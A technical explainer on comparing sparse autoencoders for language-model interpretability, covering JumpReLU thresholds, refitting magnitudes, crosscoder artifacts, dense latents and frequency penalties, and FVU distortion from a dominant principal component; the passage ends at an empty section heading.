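JumpReLU SAEs minimize squared error plus λ times the number of active latents. In the one-latent case, the loss is x² if the latent is inactive and λ if it is active with value x. The latent should therefore be active when x is above √λ, and its value should be x with nothing subtracted. With λ = 9, the ideal threshold is 3.

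Ordinary gradient descent can't find this threshold. Moving it from 2 to 2.001 changes nothing on a token unless the pre-activation lies between those two numbers, so the derivative is almost always zero. But the average loss over all possible tokens does change smoothly, because a few tokens always cross the threshold. Rajamanoharan and colleagues show that for a latent with threshold θ and direction d, the derivative of this average is

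(E[I | pre-activation = θ] − λ) × p(θ), where I = 2θ d · (x − x̂)

Here p(θ) is the density of pre-activations at θ. The average of I measures the error added by switching the latent off on tokens at the threshold, and λ is the penalty avoided by doing so.

Almost no token has a pre-activation of exactly θ, so training uses a surrogate gradient. It sums I − λ over the tokens in a batch whose pre-activations fall within a window of width ε around θ, then divides by ε and the batch size. The estimate is noisy if the window is too narrow, because few tokens fall inside it, and biased if the window is too wide. The JumpReLU paper used ε = 0.001 for activations with a mean square of 1.

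In the one-latent example with λ = 9, suppose θ = 2. On tokens just above the threshold, the latent fires and leaves no error, so I = 0. On tokens just below, the latent does not fire and leaves an error of about 2, so I = 2 × 2 × 2 = 8. If the two groups are equally large, the average is 4, and 4 − 9 is negative, so gradient descent raises the threshold. At θ = 3, I is 0 just above the threshold and 18 just below. The average is 9, which equals λ, so the threshold stops at √λ = 3, as it should.

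The L0 penalty provides a gradient only for the thresholds. The encoder and decoder weights train on reconstruction alone, so no penalty shrinks the latents' values.

### The comparisons of 2024

Papers published in 2024 used L1 SAEs as the baseline to improve on. Gated SAEs had better fidelity than L1 SAEs at equal L0 at nearly every site tested in a one-layer model, Pythia-2.8B and Gemma-7B, even though the L1 SAEs had dictionaries 50% wider to equalize training compute. Gao and colleagues found that TopK had lower squared error than ReLU and about the same as Gated, and that its advantage over ReLU grew with dictionary width.

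JumpReLU SAEs outperformed Gated SAEs on Gemma 2 9B. The two designs compute the same kind of function, so the difference must come from training. The JumpReLU SAEs also had more dense latents than the Gated SAEs. BatchTopK followed at the end of the year, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso now treat it and JumpReLU as nearly equivalent.

These results established how well each kind of SAE reconstructs, but not why. Blind raters found the latents of Gated SAEs only slightly more interpretable than those of L1 SAEs, by an average of 0.13 on a scale from 0 to 2 (90% confidence interval 0 to 0.26).

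### Freezing the support and refitting the magnitudes

To find out how much of a gap comes from magnitudes, researchers can freeze each SAE's support and refit the values. They run the encoder, record which latents are non-zero on each token, and keep the decoder fixed. An optimizer then finds the non-negative values for those latents that minimize the squared error. If E is an SAE's original error and E* is its refitted error, the gap between SAEs A and B splits into two parts:

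E_A − E_B = [(E_A − E_A*) − (E_B − E_B*)] + (E_A* − E_B*)

The part in square brackets comes from magnitudes, and the rest comes from the supports and the dictionary directions. In the table's row for L0 = 2, refitting changes (7, 3) to (10, 6) and lowers the error from 28 to 10, so magnitudes account for the entire gap of 18.

Gao and colleagues ran this test on ReLU and TopK SAEs. Refitting tended to raise the values in ReLU SAEs, as we'd expect after shrinkage, while the changes in TopK SAEs were smaller and not consistently up or down. Refitting noticeably reduced the error of both but closed only part of the gap between them, so TopK also had better supports, better directions or both.

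Two simpler tests adjust each latent by the same rule on every token. Wright and Sharkey learned one scaling factor per latent after training, which cut squared error by 6%. Also retraining the decoder cut it by 9%, and L0 stayed the same in both cases. In the Gated SAE paper, Rajamanoharan and colleagues learned a scale and a shift for each latent of L1 SAEs trained on the one-layer model. This removed the shrinkage but accounted for only a small part of the Gated SAEs' lead. Neither method can correct errors that vary from token to token, so both probably underestimate how much magnitudes matter. Even so, both results are consistent with Gao and colleagues' finding that shrinkage accounts for only part of L1 SAEs' disadvantage on language models.

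To separate bad supports from bad directions, which refitting can't do, researchers can discard the encoders and use the same search algorithm to choose latents from each dictionary. The Gated SAE paper did this with gradient pursuit, a greedy algorithm. Gated dictionaries kept a small advantage at most L0 values, but the best L1 dictionary, from an SAE with an L0 of about 99, was comparable to the best Gated one. This and other L1 dictionaries trained at high L0 often beat those from sparser L1 SAEs, even when the search could use only 10 latents. A light L1 penalty can evidently produce good directions, and much of the deficit at low L0 comes from the encoder or the effects of a heavy penalty.

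### A toy case in which refitting reverses the ranking

On synthetic data, researchers can compare the learned directions with the true ones. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* uses a small network that compresses 32 features into eight dimensions and represents 22 of them well. The SAEs have 128 latents, and a feature counts as recovered if some dictionary direction has an absolute cosine similarity of at least 0.90 with it.

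| SAE | L0 | Squared error | Features recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1, λ = 0.003 | 14.7 | 0.0031 | 15% |
| TopK, k = 13 | 12.9 | 0.0003 | 11% |
| L1, λ = 0.01 | 10.7 | 0.0033 | 23% |
| TopK, k = 9 | 9.0 | 0.0006 | 23% |
| L1, λ = 0.03 | 7.9 | 0.0052 | 27% |
| TopK, k = 6 | 6.0 | 0.0017 | 53% |
| L1, λ = 0.1 | 4.4 | 0.0143 | 77% |
| TopK, k = 4 | 4.0 | 0.0106 | 100% |

The gap in error poorly predicts how much the learned directions differ. At an L0 of about 9, the L1 SAEs have roughly six to nine times TopK's error but recover as many features. At an L0 of about 4, TopK has only 25% lower error but recovers every feature, while the L1 SAE misses about a quarter. Some of the difference in recovery at the lower L0 may come from the imperfect match on L0, since TopK's own recovery falls to 53% at an L0 of 6.

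The paper then refitted the two sparsest SAEs. Refitting removed 91.2% of the L1 SAE's error and raised its active values by 22.5% on average. It removed 64.8% of TopK's error but changed the average value by only 0.05%. TopK's values were therefore often wrong, but not systematically too low. A fair test has to refit both SAEs, because refitting only the L1 SAE would give it a correction that TopK also needs.

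Applying these percentages to the errors in the table gives refitted errors of about 0.0013 for L1 and 0.0037 for TopK, which reverses the ranking. TopK's original advantage of 0.0036 combines a 0.0061 advantage in magnitudes with a 0.0025 disadvantage in supports and directions. These figures are approximate because the refitting used a separate batch and the L1 SAE had slightly more active latents. However, the L1 SAE recovered fewer of the true features, so we can't use even the refitted error to determine which SAE has the right directions.

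The reversal probably won't carry over to language models. Each of the 22 features is present 5% of the time, so on average about 1.1 are active at once. Both SAEs use about four latents to reconstruct them in an eight-dimensional space, which leaves the optimizer a lot of freedom to fit the activation with imperfect directions. The test by Gao and colleagues is the better guide to real activations, where L0 is normally a small fraction of the number of dimensions.

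### Where an L1 penalty may do better

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that L1 SAEs did unexpectedly well in one experiment on SynthSAEBench, and they don't know why. They trained every SAE at an L0 of 25 and varied how much each feature's strength fluctuated when it fired, from a standard deviation of 0.5 up to 10. When the variation was large, the L1 SAEs' dictionary directions were the closest to the true features, even though all the SAEs got worse at reconstruction and at detecting when features were present.

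Part of the answer may be that the data also became sparser. The benchmark uses average strengths between 4 and 5 and sets negative strengths to zero. With a standard deviation of 10, about a third of the activations would be zero, so an L0 of 25 would be larger relative to the number of features present. Repeating the comparison at several L0 values would test this.

L1 SAEs are also easier to adjust to a different L0 after training. Gao and colleagues found that a TopK SAE's error gets much worse if we raise k well above its training value, and that replacing TopK with a fixed threshold also increases the error above that L0. For ReLU SAEs, a fixed threshold and TopK gave almost the same curve of error against L0. Training a TopK SAE on several values of k at once largely fixes the problem, but slightly raises the error at the original k.

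Chaudhry, Yano and Monod (2026), in *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders*, keep the L1 penalty and try to remove its bias. Their method gives each latent its own penalty weight, which is low if the latent's average activation is high. A weight of 0.1 would reduce the subtraction in the one-latent example from 1 to 0.1. The average includes tokens where the latent is inactive, so a latent with a value of 10 on 1% of tokens gets the same weight as one with a value of 0.2 on half of them. Latents that activate strongly but rarely can therefore still shrink a lot. For stability, the method adds a penalty on squared values, which also causes some shrinkage.

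Chaudhry and colleagues trained all their SAEs without the auxiliary loss that normally revives dead latents in TopK SAEs. On synthetic data with heavily overlapping directions, more than 95% of TopK's latents never fired, compared with about 41% for the new method. Gao and colleagues had up to 90% dead latents without measures to prevent them and only 7% with such measures, even in their largest SAE. The experiment therefore shows that the new method depends less on the auxiliary loss, but not that it beats TopK as it is normally trained.

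### Crosscoders with the same L0 and different conclusions

The choice of training loss can also change what researchers conclude about a model. A crosscoder is an SAE trained jointly on two models, such as a base model and the chat model made from it. Each latent has one value but two dictionary directions, one for each model. If a latent's direction has almost zero length in the base model, researchers may infer that chat training introduced the concept that the latent represents.

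In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) tested this inference on Gemma 2 2B. They trained one crosscoder with an L1 penalty and one with BatchTopK, both at an L0 of 100. The L1 crosscoder had many more latents that looked exclusive to the chat model than the BatchTopK crosscoder did, but most of its 3,176 were artifacts.

An extreme form of shrinkage is one reason a latent can wrongly look exclusive to the chat model. The L1 penalty multiplies a latent's value by the sum of the lengths of its two directions, so it subtracts λ/2 from the latent's contribution to each model. If a concept has a strength of 10 in the chat model and 3 in the base model, a penalty with λ = 6 reduces the contributions to 7 and 0, and the latent looks exclusive to the chat model.

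A shared concept can also split into two latents without increasing the L1 penalty. One shared latent with a value of 5 and two directions of length 1 has a penalty of 5 × (1 + 1) = 10, in units of λ. A chat-only latent and a base-only latent, each with a value of 5, also have a total penalty of 5 + 5 = 10. But the split raises L0 from 1 to 2, so BatchTopK discourages it. The L1 crosscoder contained such pairs with identical directions.

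Minder and colleagues tested for these artifacts by measuring how well each supposedly chat-only latent could explain the base model's activations. If the latent explained part of the base model's reconstruction error, shrinkage had hidden the concept. If it explained part of the reconstruction itself, other latents were already representing the concept. Most of the L1 crosscoder's chat-only latents failed these checks, while most of the BatchTopK crosscoder's passed.

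Minder and colleagues tested how well each crosscoder captured the difference in the models' behaviour by adding all its latents' chat contributions to the base model's activations and running the rest of the chat model. Both crosscoders closed 59% of the gap to the chat model's predictions, but they differed in which latents held this information. For the first few tokens of a response, the half of the selected BatchTopK latents that looked most chat-specific closed 50% of the gap, and the other half only 6%. In the L1 crosscoder, the half that looked most chat-specific did no better than the rest. Comparing only L0 and performance with all latents would not have revealed this problem.

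### What a gap between training losses supports

If a TopK SAE beats an L1 SAE at an L0 of 64, we can conclude that, as trained, it reconstructs activations better with 64 latents. That is enough reason to prefer it for running the model on reconstructed activations. To claim that it also selects better latents or has better directions, researchers should refit both SAEs and check that the gap remains. If it does, searching both dictionaries with the same algorithm can show whether the directions contribute to the gap.

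The 2024 tests on language models suggest that TopK and Gated would still beat L1 after refitting, but by less than the original curves show. This problem affects comparisons among TopK, BatchTopK and JumpReLU less, because none of them has a penalty that pushes values down. Their encoders can still differ in accuracy, so refitting is also worthwhile there when the gap is small.

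## Latents that fire on a large share of tokens

SAEs with the same average L0 can also differ in how often each latent fires. An SAE can reach an L0 of 50 with thousands of latents that all fire rarely, or with a few dozen that fire on half of all tokens and thousands that fire even more rarely. Latents that fire on more than 10% of tokens are called dense. They can improve an SAE's fidelity at a given L0 but are often hard to interpret. Researchers disagree about whether dense latents are a flaw of SAEs or an accurate reflection of the model.

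### L0 as a sum of firing frequencies

Let pᵢ be the firing frequency of latent i, the share of tokens on which it is non-zero. On each token, a latent adds 1 to the count of active latents if it is non-zero and 0 if it isn't. Averaged over tokens, latent i adds pᵢ, so

L0 = p₁ + p₂ + … + p_M = M × mean firing frequency

where M is the width. At equal width, two SAEs with the same L0 have the same mean firing frequency, but the spread around that mean can be very different. Here are two dictionaries of almost equal width:

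| Dictionary | Dense latents | Other latents | L0 from dense latents | L0 from others | Total L0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | None | 10,000 firing on 0.5% of tokens | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| B | 40 firing on 50% of tokens | 10,000 firing on 0.3% of tokens | 20 | 30 | 50 |

Dense latents make up only 0.4% of dictionary B, but on an average token they account for 20 of the 50 active latents.

Someone who reads B's code learns less from those 20 labels than from the other 30, because a label that applies to half of all tokens rules out little. If latents fire independently, an efficient code uses 1 bit per token to record whether a latent that fires on half of tokens is active, which is 2 bits per firing. A latent that fires on 0.5% of tokens takes about 9 bits per firing. Identifying the active latents takes about 454 bits per token for dictionary A and 335 for B, even though their L0 is equal.

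### How a dense latent earns its place

An L0 penalty adds the same amount, λ, to the loss each time a latent fires, whether the latent is frequent or rare. TopK selection also doesn't depend on how often a latent fires on other tokens.

Suppose the activations vary along one direction on every token, and their coefficient is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 10. With λ = 9, the ideal JumpReLU threshold is again 3. One latent covers coefficients above 3, which occur on 38% of tokens. A second latent with the opposite direction covers coefficients below −3, which occur on another 38%. Together they add 0.76 to L0 and reduce the squared error along this direction from 100 to 0.7.

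That is a reduction of about 130 per unit of L0. A rare latent with a perpendicular direction would need a typical strength above 11 to match this. So training can produce dense latents because some directions vary a lot on most tokens, whether or not people can interpret that variation.

### How common dense latents are

In the JumpReLU study, Rajamanoharan and colleagues measured firing frequencies over 10,000 sequences of 1,024 tokens for SAEs with about 131,000 latents. JumpReLU and TopK SAEs consistently had more dense latents than Gated SAEs with the same substituted loss, and JumpReLU SAEs had no more than TopK SAEs. Very sparse SAEs of all three kinds had almost no dense latents.

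The ranking depends on the cut-off. With a cut-off of 1% of tokens, Gated SAEs had about as many high-frequency latents as JumpReLU SAEs, and considerably more among the SAEs with the best fidelity. The reason is visible in histograms for SAEs with an L0 of about 70, where JumpReLU and TopK had a small separate cluster of very frequent latents, while Gated had a bulge of latents that fired on between 1% and 10% of tokens.

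Dense latents made up at most 0.06% of a dictionary, or about 79 out of 131,072. They could still account for a sizable part of L0, which is the sum of all latents' firing frequencies. If there were 79, each firing on at least 10% of tokens, they would contribute at least 7.9 to L0. If each fired on half of all tokens, they would contribute 39.5. The SAEs all had L0s below 100, so in the densest of them this group could have supplied anywhere from 8% to about 40% of the active latents on an average token. Narrowing this range requires the latents' firing frequencies as well as their published share of the dictionary.

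In a footnote, Rajamanoharan and colleagues raised the related worry that Gated SAEs may already be close to the best fidelity an SAE can reach without dense latents. If so, removing dense latents would erase JumpReLU's lead over Gated SAEs at equal L0.

### A penalty on firing frequency

A 2025 research update from Google DeepMind, by Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, tested what happens when training discourages dense latents. The researchers described these latents as often seemingly uninterpretable. They kept the JumpReLU design but added a term to the penalty that is quadratic in firing frequency. We can write the new penalty as

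λ Σ (pᵢ + pᵢ² / p₀)

with each pᵢ estimated from the current training batch. The first terms sum to λ × L0, the ordinary penalty. The constant p₀ is the frequency at which the second term becomes as large as the first. Latents that fire much less often than p₀ pay almost the same as before, while very frequent latents pay much more.

With p₀ = 0.1, the sum is 52.5 for dictionary A and 150.9 for dictionary B, although both have an L0 of 50. In the example with the normally distributed coefficient, the new term raises the ideal thresholds from 3 to about 7.2. Each latent in the pair then fires on 24% of tokens instead of 38%, and the squared error along the direction rises from 0.7 to about 8.5. The SAE can use the freed L0 elsewhere, but the ordinary penalty would already have led to that allocation if it gave lower error at the same L0, so some loss of fidelity at equal L0 is expected.

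Smith and colleagues also considered dropping the linear term and penalizing only squared frequencies, which at a fixed L0 is equivalent to minimizing the variance of the frequencies. They rejected this penalty because it penalizes very rare latents too little and pulls all frequencies toward the mean, so the dictionary loses both its rarest and its densest latents.

On layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, the penalty largely eliminated dense latents and left the rest of the frequency distribution nearly unchanged. SAEs trained with the penalty had slightly worse reconstruction at a given L0 than standard JumpReLU SAEs, but still compared favourably with TopK and Gated SAEs. JumpReLU therefore kept most of its advantage without dense latents, which is evidence against the worry in the footnote.

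In a comment on *JumpReLU SAEs + Early Access to Gemma 2 SAEs*, one of the researchers recalled that replacing the L0 penalty with an L1 penalty made JumpReLU's curves no better than those of Gated SAEs. The researcher guessed that this change would also remove dense latents, but the team had not checked.

McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, later used an aggressive frequency penalty on SAEs for Gemma 3 models and eliminated every latent that fired on more than 10% of tokens. According to *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, all the models in the release were trained with such a penalty. A new design compared with these SAEs at equal L0 should therefore be trained with a similar penalty. Otherwise it can gain fidelity from dense latents that the penalty eliminated from the released SAEs.

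### Weighting interpretability by frequency

Dense latents can also distort interpretability scores. Researchers usually score a sample of latents and average the scores with equal weight. Smith and colleagues describe an extreme case, an SAE in which a small group of latents reconstructs the whole activation, while a far larger group responds to specific pairs of consecutive tokens. The larger group is easy to label and contributes almost nothing to the reconstruction, but it determines the average score.

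Their alternative weights each latent's score sᵢ by its firing frequency:

weighted score = Σ pᵢ sᵢ / L0

The weighted average is the expected score of the latent behind a randomly chosen firing in a body of text. Suppose the dense latents in dictionary B score 0.2 and all other latents in both dictionaries score 0.7. The plain average is 0.70 for both dictionaries. The weighted average is 0.70 for A and (20 × 0.2 + 30 × 0.7) / 50 = 0.50 for B.

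Smith and colleagues scored each latent by having a language model write an explanation of it from examples of text. The model then used the explanation to predict how strongly the latent would fire on other passages, and the score was the rank correlation between predicted and actual strengths. Plain averages of the scores showed no clear pattern across SAE designs, though Gated and TopK were slightly ahead at some sparsity levels. Weighted averages fell as L0 rose for nearly all SAEs. Within each SAE, latents that fired more often tended to score lower.

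The frequency penalty tended to improve the weighted score compared with standard JumpReLU, but Gated SAEs seemed to do best at low L0. At high L0, the scores of the penalized SAEs rose again with L0, which the researchers could not explain. Some frequent latents in these SAEs were interpretable, so frequency alone is a poor test of whether a latent is useful.

These results affect how to interpret the interpretability study in Rajamanoharan et al.'s 2024 JumpReLU paper, which scored 1,000 latents per SAE and found broadly similar scores for Gated, TopK and JumpReLU. If at most 0.06% of latents are dense, a random sample of 1,000 contains fewer than one dense latent on average. The study could therefore compare typical latents, but it had almost no chance of detecting a problem with the ones that fire most.

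### Doubts about removing dense latents

Smith and colleagues were unsure whether their penalty made SAEs better. They had not tested it on practical tasks such as steering a model, and they said dense latents might represent something meaningful that nobody had yet interpreted.

They also pointed out that the penalty might just split a dense latent into several rarer ones that are equally hard to interpret. The formula strongly favors such a split. With p₀ = 0.1, a latent that fires on half of all tokens contributes 0.5 + 2.5 = 3 to the sum. If five latents with the same direction each cover a fifth of those tokens, they contribute 5 × (0.1 + 0.1) = 1. L0 and the reconstruction stay the same, and no latent counts as dense any more. An encoder may not be able to divide the tokens so neatly, but a histogram with no dense latents doesn't rule out a rougher split.

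A reader of the update objected that the penalty has no principled basis, whereas ordinary sparsity penalties relate to code length. The calculation for dictionaries A and B supports this objection, since dense latents take fewer bits to identify per firing than rare ones. The researchers replied that an ad hoc training method is fine if the evaluation measures what people care about. The case for the penalty then depends on the interpretability scores, and the reader doubted that those scores capture what matters.

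### Evidence that dense latents reflect the model

*Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo et al., 2025) argues that many dense latents represent properties the model uses on most tokens. If this is right, penalizing latents for firing often can make an SAE describe the model less accurately.

Their main experiment tested whether dense latents come from the activations or from the training process. They trained a TopK SAE on layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B, then trained a new SAE on the same activations with the subspace spanned by the dense latents removed. As a control, they trained another SAE after instead removing the subspace spanned by an equal number of non-dense latents. They ran both the experiment and the control at SAE widths of 16,384 and 32,768.

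Removing the dense subspace left almost no dense latents in the new SAE, while the control SAE still had many. Longer training didn't eliminate dense latents, whose number stabilized within about the first 100,000 steps. The workshop abstract *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* reports that SAEs with different random starting points learn the same dense subspace but different individual latents within it.

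The experiment makes it unlikely that dense latents are an accident of training, but it doesn't establish that they are features, meaning properties the model represents. The normally distributed coefficient in the earlier example would give the same result even if it were noise, because removing its direction would also remove the pair of latents. The individual latents are also unstable, which is another reason for caution. Sun and colleagues note that dense latents may span the right subspace without lining up with the features in it, or may combine many sparse features.

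The case for meaning therefore rests on their attempt to classify the dense latents in published JumpReLU SAEs for Gemma 2 2B. They found six classes:

| Class | What the latents track | Test for membership |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Distance from the start of a sentence, paragraph or text | Rank correlation above 0.4 in size |
| Context-binding | The current topic, which differs from text to text | Steering changes the topic as predicted in over 75% of cases |
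| Nullspace | Directions with little direct effect on the predicted token | Over 0.2 of the encoder direction, by their measure, lies in the 10 weakest output directions |
| Alphabet | The first letter of the next token | At least 90 of the 100 most affected tokens share a first letter |
| Meaningful-word | Nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs | Word class predicts firing with an AUC above 0.75 |
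| PCA | The first principal component of the activations | Cosine similarity above 0.75 |

The evidence for the nullspace latents is some of the best because the researchers intervened on the model. Removing the direction of one such latent changed the model's uncertainty about the next token far more than removing the directions of random latents. The effect shrank when they froze the scaling factor in the model's final normalization step, which suggests that the model uses this direction to adjust its confidence. Removing the directions of other nullspace latents had hardly any effect.

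Sun and colleagues also tested the context-binding latents by steering the model toward one latent of an opposite pair and asking a second language model to judge which latent's examples the new text resembled. When the examples came from the same document, the judge found 2% to 5% of cases unclear for the 11 best-performing pairs, compared with 53% to 80% when the examples came from other documents. The latents may therefore mark whichever topic is active in a given document, with no fixed meaning across documents. Such a latent would score poorly on a standard interpretability metric because the metric tests one explanation on many texts.

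The classes also depend on the layer. Position latents for sentences and paragraphs appear mostly before layer 10, and context-binding latents appear in the middle layers. Alphabet latents become dense only at the last layer, where 21 of them made up 20% of all dense latents. This implies about 105 dense latents in a dictionary of 16,384, or 0.6%, which is ten times the maximum share in the JumpReLU study but a similar number of latents. The comparison is loose because the models and layers differ, but it is another reason to report dense latents by their contribution to L0 and not as a share of the dictionary.

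The six classes together covered less than half of the dense latents. The evidence supports keeping some dense latents, but gives little reason to assume that an unexplained one is either meaningful or junk.

### Two latents for one signed coefficient

Most dense latents come in pairs that point in opposite directions. Sun and colleagues measured this with an antipodality score. For latent i, it is the highest value over all other latents j of

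cos(encoder i, encoder j) × cos(decoder i, decoder j)

If the encoder directions have a cosine similarity of −0.98 and the decoder directions −0.97, the score is 0.95. Two nearly identical latents would also score high, but the researchers found no such duplicates. Most dense latents, especially those that fire on more than 30% of tokens, scored over 0.9. This held for TopK and JumpReLU SAEs and on GPT-2 and Gemma 2 2B.

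The opposite pairs exist because latents in these SAEs can't be negative. A coefficient that runs from −20 to 20 needs one latent for its positive values and another for its negative ones. *AbsTopK* (2025) proposes keeping the k values with the largest magnitudes, along with their signs, so that one latent can cover both ends of an axis such as positive and negative sentiment. Dorrell (2026) reports in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* that the pairs disappear when SAEs use this kind of activation function.

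A signed latent doesn't lower L0. In the example with a normally distributed coefficient, the two latents each fire on 38% of tokens and together add 0.76 to L0. Because they never fire together, one signed latent in their place would fire on 76% of tokens and add the same amount. The signed SAE uses one dictionary entry where the other SAE needs two, so at equal L0 and width it has room for more directions. *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) addresses this in its synthetic tests by giving ordinary SAEs credit for a signed axis if they learn both of its halves.

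Pairs of opposite latents also affect the count of dense latents. If each latent in a pair fires on 6% of tokens, both fall below the 10% cut-off, but the coefficient they share is active on 12%. A signed SAE with the same reconstruction would have one dense latent in place of the pair, and would look denser in a histogram.

### The decoder bias

The decoder bias acts like a latent that fires on every token with a constant value of 1, but L0 doesn't include it. Including it would add 1 to the L0 of every SAE with a bias, so comparisons between those SAEs wouldn't change.

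It matters when one method lacks a bias. Suppose the average activation has length 10 and the activations have variance 25. With no latents active and the bias equal to the average, the squared error is 25 and FVU is 1. Without a bias, the error is 25 + 10² = 125 and FVU is 5. The method without a bias has to use active latents to make up this difference, while the other gets it for free. (PCA, which normally subtracts the mean first, raises a similar question about components that are always on.)

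The bias also changes how often the other latents need to fire. Suppose a feature has strength 10 on 60% of tokens and 0 on the rest. If the bias contains none of the feature's direction, one latent has to fire on 60% of tokens. If the bias contains 10 units of it, a latent with the opposite direction can cancel them on the other 40%. The reconstruction is the same, but L0 is lower by 0.2. The latent now marks the absence of the feature, which may be harder to recognise from examples. Sun and colleagues found a group of dense latents whose directions line up with the decoder bias, as we'd expect if such latents offset the bias in this way.

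Dorrell works out when an SAE needs two latents to represent a single varying coefficient. In an idealised SAE with a very light L1 penalty, each coefficient is penalised by its distance from the bias, so the best bias is the median, which minimises the average distance. If five tokens have strengths 0, 0, 0, 6 and 10, the median is 0, and one latent covers the two tokens above it. If the strengths are 0, 0, 4, 6 and 10, the median is 4. Two tokens lie above the bias and two below, so the SAE needs a pair of opposite latents. The total distance is 16, compared with 20 if the bias were 0.

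In general, a coefficient gets one latent if it is at its minimum on more than half of the tokens, and a pair otherwise. No latent fires on more than half of the tokens, because no more than half of the values can lie on one side of the median. This matches the observation that dense latents rarely fire on more than 50% of tokens. But the proof assumes an L1 penalty, while Sun and colleagues found their pairs in TopK and JumpReLU SAEs. If the penalty were on the number of firings instead, the best bias in the second example would be 0, which gives three firings rather than four, and one latent would fire on 60% of tokens. The theory explains why pairs are a natural solution, but not yet why the 50% limit appears in SAEs without an L1 penalty.

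Some newer designs have much larger components that L0 doesn't count. McDougall and colleagues trained transcoders with a skip connection, a learned linear map from the input straight to the output, which contributes on every token but adds nothing to L0. These transcoders had a lower FVU at a given L0 than those without the skip connection. This is expected because the latents no longer have to represent the linear part of the computation, so the lower FVU is little evidence that the latents themselves are better.

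### Reporting dense and sparse latents separately

The first control is to publish the histogram of firing frequencies for each SAE in a comparison. With a linear vertical axis, dictionary B's 40 dense latents are invisible next to its other 10,000. Rajamanoharan and colleagues used a logarithmic vertical axis to make the dense cluster visible. A plot of how much each frequency range contributes to L0 would be more informative, and B's dense latents would make up 40% of its area.

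All the firing frequencies must be measured on the same text. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) looks for latents that fire on more than 10% of tokens in at least one language. A latent that fires on 40% of Korean tokens is dense in a Korean corpus, but it may fire on only 0.8% of tokens in a corpus that is 2% Korean.

Researchers can then split L0 into two parts, one from dense latents and one from the rest, counting an opposite pair as a single coefficient when they apply the 10% cut-off. Dictionary B's L0 splits into 20 from dense latents and 30 from the rest. If B reconstructs better than A, the next step is to vary the sparsity of both methods and compare SAEs that match on both parts. If there is no such match, researchers can remove the same dense subspace from the activations, as Sun and colleagues did, and retrain both SAEs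 on the remainder. If B's advantage disappears, it came from the dense directions, but if it persists, B is also better at representing the sparser part of the activations. Retraining takes a lot of compute, and the choice of subspace can favour the SAE that supplied it, so a fair test would remove the dense directions of both.

Researchers should report the weighted average of interpretability scores alongside the plain average. Because a random sample will miss most dense latents, researchers should score every dense latent and sample only from the others. Separate scores for the two groups are also useful, since a weighted average of 0.5 could come from a few uninterpretable dense latents or from mediocre latents throughout the dictionary.

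## When one direction holds most of the activation variance

An equal-L0 plot can also be misleading on the fidelity axis when one direction dominates the activations. Delisle and Tan found that a single direction, the first principal component (PC1), held between 70% and 99.9% of the activation variance in the middle layers of ten language models.

### Massive activations

This variance comes from massive activations, a few extremely large values in the activation vectors of a few tokens. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) named them and found some about 100,000 times larger than other values. In LLaMA2-7B, they occur in only two entries of the vector, and only on the first token and the first full stop or line break. Their size hardly depends on the text, so they act like a constant that the model adds at those tokens.

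The same tokens are usually attention sinks, which later tokens attend to heavily even though they carry little meaning. Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, stopped the first feed-forward block of LLaMA3 8B from writing to the first token, and both the massive activations and the attention sinks disappeared. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) also treats the sinks as a consequence of massive activations. But Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, found that changing a model's normalization can suppress massive activations while leaving the sinks in place.

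The middle layers are the worst affected because one or two early blocks add the huge values, the following layers carry them forward, and a few late blocks cancel them. In Pythia-160M, PC1's share of the variance rises from 10% after the first layer to 93% after the fourth, then falls to 45% after the eleventh.

A small fraction of tokens can produce such a share. Suppose ordinary variation contributes a variance of 100, spread over many directions, and 1% of tokens also have a value of 600 along one further direction, where all other tokens have a value of 0. The variance along that direction is 0.01 × 0.99 × 600² = 3,564, or 97% of the total.

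### FVU along PC1 and outside it

Let e be the reconstruction error x − x̂ on a token. We can split it into a part along PC1 and a part perpendicular to PC1, and the squared lengths of the two parts add up to ‖e‖². If the activations have variance V and PC1's share is w, the variance along PC1 is wV and the variance outside it is (1 − w)V. Dividing each part of the error by its own variance gives

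FVU = w × FVU along PC1 + (1 − w) × FVU outside PC1

In Delisle and Tan's SAEs, the error along PC1 was less than 0.3% of the total error. Dropping the first term gives

FVU outside PC1 ≈ FVU / (1 − w)

The reported score therefore understates the remaining error by a factor of about 1/(1 − w). On nine models, this approximation was within 0.2% of the measured ratio.

For Qwen-2.5-7B, the fraction of variance along PC1 is w = 0.99888. The FVU is 0.00037, so the SAE explains 99.96% of the total variance. But only 0.00112 of the variance lies outside PC1, and the SAE leaves a third of that unexplained (0.00037/0.00112 = 0.33). The table gives results for six of the models, all with TopK SAEs at k = 64.

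| Model | PC1's share of variance | FVU | FVU outside PC1 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 0.0004 | 0.330 | 891 |
| GPT-2 | 96.9% | 0.0044 | 0.141 | 32 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.7% | 0.0083 | 0.255 | 31 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 96.2% | 0.0086 | 0.227 | 26 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 77.6% | 0.0467 | 0.208 | 4.5 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 69.3% | 0.0667 | 0.217 | 3.3 |

Going by FVU alone, the Qwen SAE looks more than 100 times better than the Gemma-2-2B SAE. Outside PC1 it is considerably worse.

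One might object that PC1 is part of the activation, so an SAE deserves credit for reconstructing it. The models certainly need it. When Delisle and Tan replaced Qwen's PC1 coefficient with its average, the model's loss rose from 2.58 to 8.44. But in GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B, using the average for the token's position in the text left the loss almost unchanged, so the coefficient contains little that the position doesn't already determine. In these two models, most of the FVU score reflects how well the SAE reproduces a nearly predictable number. (In Qwen the loss still rose to 4.44, so the coefficient carries more there.)

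### The effect on comparisons at equal L0

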